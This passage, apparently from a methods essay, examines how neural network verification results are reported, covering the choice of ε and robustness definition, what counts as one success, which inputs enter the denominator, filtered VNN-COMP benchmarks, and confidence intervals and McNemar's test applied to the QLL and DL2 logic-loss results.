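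Regions can also include inputs that are not images. A black pixel has brightness 0, so a cube with ε = 0.1 allows it to take the impossible value −0.1. In *A Generalised Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) avoid this by keeping only the part of the cube in which every pixel lies between 0 and 1. The QLL paper's formula for the region has no such restriction. Most pixels in an MNIST picture are black, so the restriction halves the range of most pixels. This can raise the true share but not lower it, because some networks violate the property only on impossible images.

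The unit of ε depends on how a study measures distance. In *FocusBranch* (2026), ε is the number of pixels that may change, with no limit on how much each one changes. The tool verified 99.8%, 98.8% and 86.6% of queries at ε = 3, 4 and 5. Its overall rate, 87.8% of 3,189 queries, also includes harder queries at ε = 6, so it depends on the mix of sizes tested.

### The inconsistent ε in the QLL paper

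The QLL paper gives ε for strong classification robustness on Fashion-MNIST as 0.2 in the settings but 0.1 in the results table. The table uses one label for both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and the team may have written it with only MNIST in mind, which would explain the difference.

The results fit a training ε of 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST better than 0.2. The baseline's verified share on Fashion-MNIST is 41.0% at half the training ε and 0.0% at the full value. If the training ε were 0.2, the baseline would reach 41.0% at ε = 0.1, compared with 2.0% for the MNIST baseline. This would be surprising, because clothes are harder to classify than digits, although the threshold δ is slightly lower for Fashion-MNIST (0.6 against 0.7). If the training ε is 0.1, the baseline's verified share is lower on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST at both sizes, with 41.0% against 66.6% at ε = 0.05 and 0.0% against 2.0%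 at ε = 0.1.

That is a guess from the pattern of results, and the settings in the team's public code might resolve it. The answer matters for comparisons with MNIST or another study, but not for the comparison between logics, provided all the networks used the same ε. QLL leads DL2 by 15.0 points at half the training value and by 83.8 at the full value, whatever those values are.

### Three properties called robustness

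Two papers can use the same region and still prove different things about it. At least three requirements go by the name of robustness:

- **Standard robustness:** the output moves by at most δ, so ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ.
- **Strong classification robustness:** the true class scores at least δ, so f(x)_y ≥ δ.
- **Classification robustness:** the true class ranks first, so f(x)_y ≥ f(x)_i for every class i.

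Ślusarz and colleagues use "robustness" for standard robustness, whose definition does not involve the true class. Raising δ makes standard robustness easier to satisfy but strong classification robustness harder.

Suppose a network looks at a 7 and only the scores for 7 and 9 matter. Let δ be 0.5 for standard robustness, measured by the largest change in any score, and 0.7 for strong classification robustness. The following invented scores show how the three requirements can disagree about one changed picture:

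| Original scores (7, 9) | Scores after the change (7, 9) | Output moves by at most 0.5 | 7 scores at least 0.7 | 7 ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0, 1.0 | 2.0, 4.0 | No | Yes | No |
| 1.0, 0.9 | 0.9, 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.6, −3.0 | 0.5, −3.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2.0, 1.0 | 6.0, 1.0 | No | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, the label changes from 7 to 9, but the network still satisfies strong classification robustness because 2.0 is above 0.7. In the second row, the label changes even though both scores barely change.

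The success rate can vary widely with the strictness of the property. Casadio and colleagues checked one Fashion-MNIST network against several definitions of robustness at ε = 0.1. The network met standard robustness on 100% of 200 test images but classification robustness on only 34%. It met Lipschitz robustness, which is stricter still, on none. Lipschitz robustness limits the output change to L times the input change, so very small input changes may cause only very small output changes.

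The value of δ helps explain the gap between 100% and 34%. Casadio and colleagues set δ = 10 for scores that could range from −100 to 100. If each score may move by 10, the true class can lose 10 points while another class gains 10, so a lead of up to 20 can disappear. In general, standard robustness guarantees the label only where the true class leads by more than 2δ.

A network that returns the same ten scores for every picture is useless, but its verified share for standard robustness is 100% for every ε and δ because its output never changes. If all ten scores equal 1, it also meets strong classification robustness at δ = 0.7. It meets classification robustness as written in the QLL paper too, because that definition uses "at least", which allows ties. Prediction accuracy of about 10% would reveal the problem, so a verified share should be reported with prediction accuracy.

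### What δ measures when it applies to raw scores

A classifier can satisfy strong classification robustness trivially without losing accuracy. Adding 1,000 to all ten scores of any trained classifier keeps them in the same order, so the labels and the accuracy don't change. The probabilities computed from the scores don't change either, so the cross-entropy loss stays the same. But the true class now scores above 0.7 for practically any picture. Because pixel values are bounded, a large enough constant gives any classifier a share of 100% at every ε.

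A threshold on probabilities would prevent this, but softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, is hard for verifiers to handle. Casadio and colleagues left it out of their networks because Marabou did not support it.

Some of QLL's 69.2-point lead over DL2 on this property may come from such a shift rather than from more stable labels. Unlike the DL2 loss, the QLL and STL losses keep falling as the true-class score rises above δ, and training can lower them by raising all ten scores together without increasing the prediction loss.

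The published figures do not show how much the size of the region and the strictness of the property affect the result. STL's results suggest that the property may affect it. At ε = 0.1, STL ties with QLL at 93.4% on strong classification robustness but reaches only 1.4% on classification robustness, against QLL's 88.2%. The networks were trained for different properties and with different ε, so this comparison is suggestive at best. Checking classification robustness on the networks trained for strong classification robustness would answer the question directly.

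The two teams also disagree about which property is stronger. Casadio and colleagues say it is strong classification robustness, which is correct for probabilities when δ is above 0.5. Flinkow and colleagues say it is classification robustness, but with the raw scores they use, neither property implies the other, as the first and third rows of the table show.

Values of δ from different studies are hard to compare for a similar reason. The Maynooth study used δ = 3.0 and the QLL paper used 0.7 for the same property on MNIST. The larger value isn't necessarily stricter, because multiplying every score by ten would turn a score of 0.3 into 3.0 without changing any label. Shrinking all the scores also makes standard robustness easier to satisfy, although it makes the predicted probabilities less confident. Classification robustness is the only one of the three properties that neither adding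 a constant nor rescaling can affect.

One remedy is to report the lowest score the verifier can guarantee in each region. Readers can then apply any δ, although they still need to know the scale of the scores.

### Regions that are not cubes

A cube allows the same change to every input, which makes sense for pixels but less so for speeds and angles. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues use hyper-rectangles, or boxes, which set a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i for each input:

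l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i for every i

A box can surround one data point, or it can be global and not depend on any data point. A single ε can't describe the size of the region in one ACAS Xu property, which covers every situation in which the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the network's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more.

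The same paper includes a controller for a gliding drone whose inputs have very different ranges. A cube with ε = 0.1 in the original units would cover these shares of four of them:

| Input | Range | Share covered by a change of ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch angular velocity | −0.36 to 0.05 | 49% |
| Pitch angle | −0.97 to −0.07 | 22% |
| Local x-velocity | 0.97 to 3.49 | 8% |
| Global y-position | −41.68 to 4.20 | 0.4% |

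Relative to the input ranges, the cube is very large in one direction and very small in another. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025), the case study behind this controller, normalises the inputs for one of its properties to avoid this problem. If every range is rescaled to length 1, a cube with ε = 0.1 covers a fifth of each range, which for position is more than nine metres.

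The clearest way to report the size of a box is to list each input's limits in physical units, along with the width between them as a share of the input's permitted range. Volume is less useful when there are many inputs. Shortening each side of a 784-dimensional cube by 1% leaves about 0.04% of the volume, though the two cubes are almost the same for practical purposes.

Listing the limits also helps readers find mistakes. As printed, one of the drone properties applies only if the local x-velocity is at most −0.3, but that input ranges from 0.97 to 3.49. No input meets both conditions, so every network would satisfy the property automatically. The experiments must have used a different condition, because the baseline violated the property on all the random samples.

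Boxes cannot represent every region exactly. The drone counts as far above its target line when y ≥ 2 − x, so the limit on y depends on x. Flinkow and colleagues replace x in this limit with its value at a given data point. If that value is 30, the limit becomes y ≥ −28. In the property as written, x can still vary over its whole range, so the box includes the point x = 1, y = −27, where the drone is 26 metres below the line. The network would have to pitch the drone down there as well, which makes the property stricter than intended.

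### Reporting a curve or a radius

Reporting the verified share at several values of ε shows whether a lead persists across region sizes or appears at only one. Verification time grows with the number of values. With 500 images and a 30-second limit per query, verifying one network could take up to 21 hours for five values, compared with about four hours for one.

Some of those queries are unnecessary because S(ε) can only fall as ε grows. A proof at ε = 0.2 also holds at ε = 0.1, and a counterexample at 0.2 also applies at 0.3. A binary search that starts at the middle value and moves up after a proof or down otherwise finds the largest proved value of the five in at most three queries per image. This reduces the maximum time to 12.5 hours. A timeout leaves the larger values unresolved, so they may need separate queries.

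Researchers can continue this search to estimate each image's radius. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes the result as a lower bound at which the verifier proved the property and an upper bound at which it found a counterexample. Timeouts can leave a gap between the two. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) explains that a complete verifier can closely approximate the exact radius, while an incomplete one generally gives only an underestimate.

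Finding the radius to within 0.002 between 0 and 0.4 takes about eight queries, or up to four minutes per image with a 30-second limit per query. For 500 images, this takes up to about 33 hours per network. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* used a slower procedure that tried 20 values of ε for each image and network, then searched around the transition in steps of 0.002, with a limit of one hour per query. The first stage alone could take 20 hours for one image.

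The method in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* reduces this computation by saving combinations of on-off states that the verifier has ruled out at one ε and reusing them at smaller values, where they remain impossible. An attack can also lower the upper bound on the radius with little computation. For example, a counterexample whose largest pixel change is 0.13 shows that the radius is below 0.13, even if the query allowed changes of 0.2.

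Some networks provide a guaranteed radius without a separate verifier. If no class score can change by more than L times the distance the input moves, and the true class leads by g, the network still predicts that class after any input change smaller than g/(2L). With g = 3 and L = 10, the prediction holds for changes smaller than 0.15. *Lipschitz Thinking* calls this radius a certificate. It takes little time to compute, but the true radius may be much larger.

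Results at a few values of ε already give a lower bound on the average radius:

average radius ≥ ε₁ · S(ε₁) + (ε₂ − ε₁) · S(ε₂) + (ε₃ − ε₂) · S(ε₃)

The verified shares from the dice slides give an average of at least 0.8/255 for the baseline, 2.8/255 for DL2 and 15.3/255 for the new logic. DL2's advantage over the baseline is visible in these averages but almost vanishes at ε = 16/255. An average can hide differences between images, so it is most useful alongside the curve.

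Researchers can use the same approach instead of fixing the level of strictness. The gliding-drone case study looks for the threshold L at which each network passes, so each network's result is a number rather than a pass or fail at one arbitrary setting.

A curve is meaningful only if each point uses the same ε for every image and network. Some benchmarks deliberately vary ε. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) chooses a separate ε for each image, between 0 and 16/255, by raising it after a proof and lowering it after a violation until the query is suitably difficult. This is a reasonable way to test a verifier's speed, but it gives more robust images a larger ε, so the share of proofs is a poor measure of how robust the networks are.

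## What is being counted: inputs, properties or whole networks?

The percentage of successful proofs also depends on what counts as one success. Suppose a verifier checks classification robustness on 100 pictures of digits. The true digit has nine rivals, so each picture needs nine checks, one per rival. On 30 of the pictures, one rival can outscore the true digit somewhere in the region. The verifier proves all the other checks. A study could report this result in several ways:

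| Unit | What counts as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-query | The solver proves one check on one picture | 870 of 900 (96.7%) |
| Test input | The solver proves all nine checks on one picture | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Property | The network is robust on all 100 pictures | Fails |
| Network | The network has every property required of it | Fails |

A query covers one property on one region. It can consist of several sub-queries, each of which the solver solves separately.

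The share of sub-queries says little about the share of inputs. If each input needs k sub-queries and the solver proves a share c of them, the share of inputs that pass lies between

max(0, 1 − k(1 − c))  and  c

In the example, the share of pictures that pass could be anywhere from 70% to 96.7%. It is 70% because each failed check belongs to a different picture. With 100 classes, each picture is checked against 99 rival classes, so a solver could prove 99% of the checks while only 1% of the pictures pass.

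A timeout on one check can likewise leave the whole picture undecided. A picture is verified if the solver proves all nine checks, falsified if it refutes any of them, and undecided otherwise. If the solver times out on one check for every picture and proves the rest, 11.1% of the checks but 100% of the pictures are undecided.

### How one property becomes several sub-queries

Verifiers accept only a narrow kind of question. A query in the VNN-LIB format, as *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) describes it, lists conditions and asks whether some input satisfies all of them at once. For a picture of a 7, classification robustness takes this form in a few steps:

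1. The property requires that, for every picture in the cube, 7 scores at least as high as 0, and at least as high as 1, and so on.
2. Its negation is that some picture in the cube gives 0 a higher score than 7, or gives 1 a higher score than 7, and so on.
3. Splitting the negation at each "or" leaves nine sub-queries. Each combines the limits on the 784 pixels with one comparison of scores.
4. The property holds on the cube if none of the nine sub-queries has a solution.

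*Vehicle* (2022), an early paper about the specification language used in the QLL experiments, describes this procedure. Negation turns "and" into "or", so every "and" in a requirement adds sub-queries. An "or" becomes an "and", which fits inside a single sub-query. In a counterexample to Exactly-One, for instance, the network predicts neither or both of two opposite faces, so each pair needs two sub-queries.

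These rules imply the following numbers for the QLL properties:

| Property | Sub-queries per picture |
|---|---|
| Strong classification robustness | 1 |
| Classification robustness | 9 |
| Clothing/Footwear | 3 for a garment, 5 for a shoe, 0 for trousers or a bag |
| Not-Both | 3 |
| Exactly-One | 6 |

The actual numbers may be higher, because the compiler sometimes has to split a sub-query further when it removes variables from a specification.

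A requirement over a dataset, such as "for each of these 100 pictures", uses "and" to join 100 groups of sub-queries into one property with one answer. To report a percentage, researchers have to keep the answer for each picture separate. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, describe the compiled result as a tree whose internal nodes are "and" or "or" and whose leaves are queries for the Marabou verifier. Vehicle stores the outcome of every leaf, so a study that uses it could report results for several units without running the verifier again.

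Vehicle rejects specifications that alternate "for every" and "there exists", or that contain non-linear conditions, because the verifier, Marabou, cannot handle them. These properties are left out of the success rate's denominator rather than counted as failures.

Other tools package the same property differently. According to Ladner and colleagues, a robustness specification in VNN-COMP lists all the rival classes as alternatives within one instance. The 100 pictures in the opening example would therefore make 100 VNN-COMP instances, but 900 Marabou sub-queries under Vehicle's rules. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) defines a query's meaning relative to a separate description of how the network computes, so even identical query text can refer to exact real numbers or to a particular version of ONNX.

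### What the QLL percentages count

In the QLL paper, Flinkow and colleagues define constraint satisfaction as a share of test inputs, but refer to "verification instances" in their results table. The rounding of their figures suggests they counted images.

The dice test set has 68 pictures, so five networks give 340 results if each picture counts once. Every verified and undecided percentage for Not-Both matches a whole number of results out of 340. For example, 82.4% is 280 out of 340 and 77.9% is 265. Counting three sub-queries per picture would give 1,020 results, and there would be no reason to expect every percentage to match a multiple of 1/340. The match suggests that the team counted each picture once and checked the whole test set for this property.

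The paper doesn't state the size of its MNIST and Fashion-MNIST subsets, but the same method suggests that each probably has 100 pictures. With one exception, their verified and undecided percentages are all multiples of 0.2, as expected with 100 pictures for each of five networks. The baseline's constant 19.0% on Clothing/Footwear would then represent 19 pictures of trousers and bags.

If the time limit still applies to each sub-query, a picture that needs nine of them could take up to 270 seconds, and the shares of undecided results for different properties would reflect different amounts of computation.

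### Properties without test inputs

A global property covers a region that does not depend on any data point, so there are no test inputs to count. Daggitt and colleagues verify a controller that keeps a simulated car on a straight road in a crosswind. The controller receives the current and previous readings of the car's distance from the centre of the road. For every pair of readings within 3.25 metres of the centre, it must satisfy

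−1.25 < output + 2 · current − previous < 1.25

Vehicle turns this property into two Marabou sub-queries, one for values that are too high and one for values that are too low. If the solver proves one and refutes the other, a score of 50% would be meaningless, because the controller fails the property and the proof that the car will stay on the road no longer applies.

Researchers could divide the region into cells and report the share that pass, but that share would depend on the grid. Suppose the controller violates the property only in one area, small enough to fit inside a single cell of either a 10 × 10 or a 100 × 100 grid. Then 99% of cells pass on the first grid and 99.99% on the second. Comparing networks this way is reasonable only if researchers use the same cells for each one, and even then a high share does not prove that the property holds throughout the region.

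For a global property, the natural unit to count is the network. The VNN-COMP benchmark cersyve has two networks for each of nine control tasks, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. Its safety conditions must hold in every state within fixed bounds, so each of the 18 networks passes or fails as a whole. To compare logic losses on such a property, researchers could train many networks with each logic and report the share that pass. That would take far more training than testing one network on many images.

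### How the unit can reverse a ranking

The ACAS Xu benchmark has 45 networks and ten properties. Ladner and colleagues apply properties 1–4 to all 45 networks and each of properties 5–10 to a single network, so the total is

4 × 45 + 6 × 1 = 186 queries

Suppose two training methods, A and B, each produce a full set of 45 networks. Method A's networks all satisfy properties 1–3 but fail every other query. Of Method B's networks, 30 satisfy every property that applies to them, including properties 5–10, and the other 15 satisfy none.

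| Unit | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries proved, out of 186 | 135 (72.6%) | 126 (67.7%) |
| Properties proved on every network they apply to, out of 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Average of the ten properties' success rates | 30.0% | 86.7% |
| Networks with all applicable properties proved, out of 45 | 0 | 30 |

Method A scores higher when results are counted by query, but method B does when they are counted by property or by network. Properties 5–10 make up 3.2% of the queries but 60% of the weight when every property counts equally. If an aircraft needs all 45 networks to be safe, neither method is good enough.

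The choice of what to count should depend on how people will use the networks. Counting networks makes sense if an engineer can deploy the 30 good ones and discard the rest. Counting queries is useful for measuring a verifier's workload, but it gives a property more weight just because it applies to more networks.

A similar reversal occurs in the VNN-COMP results. The competition scores each tool relative to the best tool on each benchmark, so a benchmark with 45 queries counts as much as one with 1,080. In the 2026 regular track, the tool Bright gave 2,048 answers and NNV gave 1,991, but NNV came fifth with 1,149.5 points and Bright came seventh with 1,000.5. Neither tool appears in the list of incorrect results, so penalties do not explain the difference. Entering more benchmarks helps when each one counts equally, and NNV took part in 19 while Bright took part in 11.

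### Training until the property holds

Some methods continue until the verifier proves the property. Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, train a network and search for counterexamples. If they find any, they correct the outputs, add the corrected examples and nearby points to the training data, and train a new network from random weights. They repeat this until no counterexample exists.

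They test the method on a household robot whose network rates how appropriate eight actions are. One property requires mopping the floor to be the least appropriate action whenever a child is within 0.6 metres. This property is global because it covers every possible combination of the network's 28 inputs. They tried five network shapes with three learning rates each, and all 15 runs ended with a proof.

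A success rate of 100% says little here because the method stops only when it succeeds. The differences appear in the cost:

| | Child property | Human/animal property |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of training | 16–65 | 2–136 |
| Total time | 14 minutes to 2.5 hours | 43 seconds to 14.3 hours |
| Prediction loss of the first network | 0.059–0.066 | 0.059–0.063 |
| Prediction loss of the final network | 0.061–0.067 | 0.066–0.161 |

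The human/animal property requires that, in every scenario, mopping near a person be no more appropriate than mopping near an animal. In the worst run, getting a proof of this property raised the loss from 0.060 to 0.161. In a table that listed only the number of proved properties, this network would look the same as one whose loss barely changed.

The all-or-nothing result also does not show partial progress. A network on the 40th round still counts as a failure even if it violates the property only in a tiny part of the region. Zavatteri and colleagues acknowledge that the loop could run for a very long time or forever, though they argue that it should stop with high probability. A study with a fixed computing budget would need to report how many runs finished.

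Comparing their 100% with the 46.0% that QLL reaches for classification robustness on MNIST would be misleading. The 100% refers to runs that ended with a proof over a whole input space, whereas the 46.0% refers to small regions around test pictures, and none of the five QLL networks had to pass on every picture. The two approaches can also be combined, and Zavatteri and colleagues suggest adding constraints to the training loss so that their loop needs fewer rounds. The benefit of a logic loss would then be shorter training, and the verified share would stay at 100%.

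### Which inputs belong in the denominator?

Studies that count test inputs can differ in which ones they include. The main options are all test inputs, a random subset, or only those the network classifies correctly.

Testing a random subset gives an estimate of the share of inputs that can be verified in the full test set, and the sampling error shrinks as the subset grows. Flinkow and colleagues use the same subset for every network in the QLL experiments, which prevents one method from receiving easier pictures by chance.

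The verified share depends on whether misclassified inputs are counted. A misclassified picture always fails a classification robustness check, because the region being checked contains the picture itself. Excluding these pictures raises the verified share from V/N to V/C, where V is the number verified, N is the total and C is the number classified correctly. For QLL on MNIST, where average accuracy is 96.1%, the share would rise only from 46.0% to about 47.9%. The effect is much larger for less accurate networks. Ladner and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 classifier with 57.19% accuracy and 35.49% verified at ε = 8/255, which is 62.1% of the pictures it classifies correctly.

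This choice can also reverse a ranking. Suppose network A classifies 90 of 100 pictures correctly and is provably robust on 63 of them, while network B classifies 60 correctly and is provably robust on 48. A leads by 63% to 48% over all the pictures, but B leads by 80% to 70% when each network is scored only on the pictures it classifies correctly. B benefits from misclassifying hard pictures, because its score then excludes them. Researchers who want to exclude errors can avoid this problem by using only the pictures that all the networks classify correctly and reporting how many remain.

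The success rate also depends on whether it includes inputs that satisfy the property automatically. In the robot data, 98% of the examples satisfy the child property only because no child is within 0.6 metres. Another 0.5% satisfy it because mopping has the lowest rating, and 1.5% violate it. The property therefore holds for 98.5% of all examples, but for only about a quarter of those with a child within 0.6 metres.

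Clothing/Footwear has a milder version of this problem because it places no requirement on trousers or bags. If these make up 19 of every 100 pictures checked, removing them gives the following results at ε = 0.1:

| Network | Verified, all pictures | Verified, garments and shoes only |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19.0% | 0% |
| DL2 | 31.0% | 14.8% |
| QLL (p = 1) | 97.4% | 96.8% |

The ranking stays the same, but QLL's share is now 6.5 times DL2's, up from 3.1 times. The narrower denominator shows more clearly how often training produced a network that met the requirement.

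### Filtered benchmarks

Competition organisers want queries that separate good verifiers from weak ones, so many VNN-COMP benchmarks leave out pictures that are easy to settle. Ladner and colleagues describe several filters:

- For the vision transformers (ViT), the proposers removed pictures that a simple bound method could verify. They also removed those for which PGD found a counterexample, using 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. They then drew 100 of the remaining pictures for each of two networks.
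- For CIFAR-100, they removed pictures that the simple bound method could verify but kept some with known counterexamples, which make up about 18% of the benchmark.
- For the certified-training classifiers, the proposer chose queries by solving time, so 30% of them had timed out, compared with about 5% on the full test sets.

Removing easy proofs lowers the verified share, while removing easy counterexamples raises it. Doing both can push the result in either direction, as two invented networks with 1,000 test pictures each show:

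| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy proofs removed | 500 | 200 |
| Easy counterexamples removed | 300 | 700 |
| Pictures left | 200 | 100 |
| Proofs among the pictures left | 60 (30%) | 60 (60%) |
| Proofs among all 1,000 pictures | 560 (56%) | 260 (26%) |

Network B looks twice as good on the filtered pictures but is less than half as good on the whole test set. The filter depends on the network, so the two filtered sets contain different pictures.

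The ViT filter shows why a share measured on filtered pictures is not a robustness rate. The two networks correctly classify 59.78% and 62.21% of ordinary test pictures, so at most 61.0% of pictures in the full test set can be robust on average. The share could be higher on the filtered pictures because the proposers removed those that PGD could successfully attack, which should include nearly all the misclassified ones.

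Benchmark proposers sometimes influence the result through their choice of property. In one benchmark of small synthetic networks, each query compares the output with a random number, and whether it tests for above or below is also random. The proposer notes that this method favours queries with counterexamples. A low share of proofs on this benchmark reflects how he generated the queries more than it reflects the networks.

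Filtered sets are suitable for comparing verifiers on the same queries. To compare training methods, researchers need images chosen without regard to how any of the networks performs on them. They can still save time by settling easy cases with a quick method and adding them back to the totals afterwards.

### Combining accuracy with satisfaction

A network can satisfy a property while making useless predictions, so studies also need to consider accuracy. In the QLL paper, Flinkow and colleagues choose the configuration in each experiment with the highest product of average prediction accuracy and average verified share. Another option is the joint share, the fraction of inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves the property.

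The share of pictures that are both correctly classified and verified equals the product of accuracy and the verified share if correctness and verification are statistically independent, but there is little reason to expect that. For classification robustness, every verified picture is also correctly classified (apart from ties), so the joint share equals the verified share, and multiplying by accuracy penalises each misclassified picture twice. If network A has 80% accuracy and 60% verified, and network B has 95% and 55%, A has the higher joint share (60% against 55%) but B has the higher product (52% against 48%).

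The other four QLL properties do not guarantee a correct prediction. If a die shows 1, 2 and 4, a network that predicts 1, 2 and 3 satisfies Not-Both because no two of those faces are opposite, but the prediction is wrong. Two invented networks tested on 100 dice pictures show how this can affect the ranking:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 85 |
| Verified | 80 | 80 |
| Correct and verified | 70 | 80 |
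| Accuracy × verified share | 72% | 68% |

The product ranks A first, although ten of A's proofs are for pictures it gets wrong. All of B's proofs are for correct predictions, so B is better for an engineer who needs a correct prediction and a proof for the same picture.

Without the overlap, readers can only put limits on the joint share. With accuracy P and verified share S, both measured on the same inputs, it lies between

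max(0, P + S − 1)  and  min(P, S)

These limits matter for a near tie on Not-Both in the QLL paper. At ε = 4/255, STL with its parameter at 1 has 83.8% accuracy and 82.4% verified, and QLL with p = 2 has 84.1% and 82.9%. Multiplying the two percentages gives 69.1% for STL and 69.7% for QLL. If accuracy counts pictures, the joint share could be anywhere from 66.2% to 82.4% for STL and from 67.0% to 82.9% for QLL. QLL's product is higher by less than one percentage point, but either logic could have the higher joint share by a wide margin.

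Averaging before multiplying adds a smaller uncertainty. Suppose one network is 90% accurate and 20% verified, and another is 50% accurate and 80% verified. The product of their averages is 35%, but the average of their products is 29%. Accuracy varies much less between the dice networks, so the effect there is probably less than one percentage point, though that is still about as large as the gap between STL and QLL.

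The dice accuracies may be shares of labels rather than shares of pictures. Each picture has six yes-or-no labels, one for each face of the die. Several of the accuracies, including 83.6% and 83.7%, do not match any whole number of pictures out of 340, but they would fit a count of labels. A network with 83.8% of its labels right could have all six right on as few as 2.8% of the pictures. If the accuracies do count labels, the product combines a share of labels with a share of pictures, and the limits on the joint share are much wider.

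Researchers could settle these questions by publishing four counts for each network on the pictures they try to verify: correct and verified, correct but not verified, wrong but verified, and wrong and not verified. Readers could then calculate either measure.

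## Could chance or the selection of settings explain the difference between two logics?

A verified share can change even when the logic, region, verifier and time limit stay the same. Another random sample of pictures gives a slightly different percentage, and training the network again with a different seed can give a very different one. Trying several settings and reporting only the best result also tends to raise the percentage, because the best result is partly due to luck.

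### How many images did the verifier check?

At ε = 0.4, Marabou proved strong classification robustness for the Maynooth DL2 network on 73 of 500 MNIST images, or 14.6%. A 95% confidence interval shows how much this figure owes to the choice of images. The method behind it produces a range that contains the true share for about 95% of random samples. With p = V/N and z = 1.96, Wilson's formula for the two ends is

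(p + z²/2N ± z · √(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N)

| Network | Proofs | Verified share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL2, MNIST, ε = 0.4 | 73 of 500 | 14.6% | 11.8–18.0% |
| Fuzzy logic, MNIST, ε = 0.4 | 27 of 500 | 5.4% | 3.7–7.7% |
| The team's new logic, dice, ε = 16/255 | 62 of 68 | 91.2% | 82.1–95.9% |

The dice interval is more than twice as wide as DL2's because it is based on far fewer images. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z · √(p(1 − p)/N), fails near 0% and 100%. For 68 proofs out of 68, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, whereas Wilson's formula gives 94.7–100%.

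The 68 dice photographs are the whole test set, so the interval describes what to expect on new photographs of the same kind. The formula assumes the images are independent. If the photographs show the same few dice in similar light, they carry less information than 68 unrelated pictures, and the interval should be wider. Neither formula covers the uncertainty from undecided queries, which count here as not proved.

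### Comparing two networks on the same images

Some images are hard for every network, such as a 7 that looks like a 1. If researchers verify two networks on the same 500 images, a sample with unusually many hard images lowers the share verified for both networks, and much of this effect cancels out in the difference. A test that treats the results as two independent samples doesn't account for this.

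McNemar's test is designed for such pairs. It uses only the images on which the two results differ. Let b be the number of images proved for DL2 but not for fuzzy logic, and c the number proved for fuzzy logic but not for DL2. If neither network has an advantage, each of these images is equally likely to fall in either group, like a coin toss. The quantity

(b − c)² / (b + c)

then exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so a larger value is evidence of a real difference between the networks.

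The Maynooth study gives the total number of proofs for each network but not b and c. The totals determine b − c and limit b + c. At ε = 0.4, b − c is 73 − 27 = 46, and b + c is between 46, if all 27 images proved for the fuzzy logic network were also proved for the DL2 network, and 100, if no image was proved for both. The test value therefore lies between 21.2 and 46, provided the study used the same 500 images for both networks.

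| ε | Proofs for DL2 | Proofs for fuzzy logic | Lowest possible test value | Highest possible test value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 495 | 498 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 384 | 368 | 1.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 183 | 157 | 2.0 | 26.0 |
| 0.35 | 117 | 84 | 5.4 | 33.0 |
| 0.4 | 73 | 27 | 21.2 | 46.0 |

At ε = 0.35 and 0.4, DL2's lead in proofs is too large to be explained by the choice of images. Fuzzy logic's lead at ε = 0.1 is too small to distinguish from chance. Between these values, significance depends on how much the sets of images proved for each network overlap. At ε = 0.2, the difference is significant if the two networks' results differ on at most 66 images. An unpaired calculation gives DL2 a lead of 3.2 points, plus or minus 5.3, and would miss the difference whatever the overlap. Publishing the number of images proved only for the DL2 network and the number proved only for the fuzzy-logic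 network would show whether the difference is significant.

### Variation between training runs

McNemar's test compares two particular networks. It cannot show whether training again with the same two recipes would produce similar networks, and the dice results suggest that it might not.

Flinkow and Monahan report 51.5% verified for DL2 and 20.6% for the baseline at ε = 4/255, or 35 and 14 of the 68 photographs. McNemar's test gives a statistic of at least 9.0 for these totals, so the choice of photographs is unlikely to explain the difference. But in the QLL paper, Flinkow and colleagues train five networks with each method. For the Not-Both property at the same ε, they report 13.5 ± 16.2% for DL2 and 12.4 ± 12.1% for the baseline, a lead of 1.1 points for DL2 compared with 30.9 in Flinkow and Monahan's results.

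Both sets of results cover the same property and 68 test photographs, but Flinkow and Monahan may have trained with a larger ε than the paper's 4/255.

The baseline comparison is cleaner because baseline training does not involve ε. The baseline's 20.6% in the slides is within one standard deviation of the paper's average, so a different seed could easily explain the change. DL2's 51.5% is more than two standard deviations above its average in the paper. None of the paper's five DL2 networks can have reached it, because the highest of n values with mean m and standard deviation s is at most m + s(n − 1)/√n, which is 42.5% here. The slides' DL2 network was either an unusually good run, which five seeds are too few to rule out, or the product of different training settings. The slides give neither a spread nor a number of seeds, and each verified share in them corresponds to a whole number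 of photographs out of 68, as one would expect from a single network per recipe.

### The MNIST classification robustness result

For classification robustness on MNIST at ε = 0.2, the paper reports 46.0 ± 23.2% verified for QLL and 10.4 ± 21.6% for DL2. The figure after the ± sign is the standard deviation, which describes how far individual networks lie from their average. The standard error describes how far the average of five networks is likely to lie from the average of a great many. For the difference between two independent averages, it is

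√(23.2²/5 + 21.6²/5) ≈ 14.2 percentage points

QLL's lead of 35.6 points is therefore about 2.5 standard errors. With so few networks, the standard deviations are rough estimates, which raises the threshold for significance from the usual 1.96 standard errors to about 2.3. QLL's lead exceeds this, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 68 points. The result is decent evidence that QLL does better on average, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

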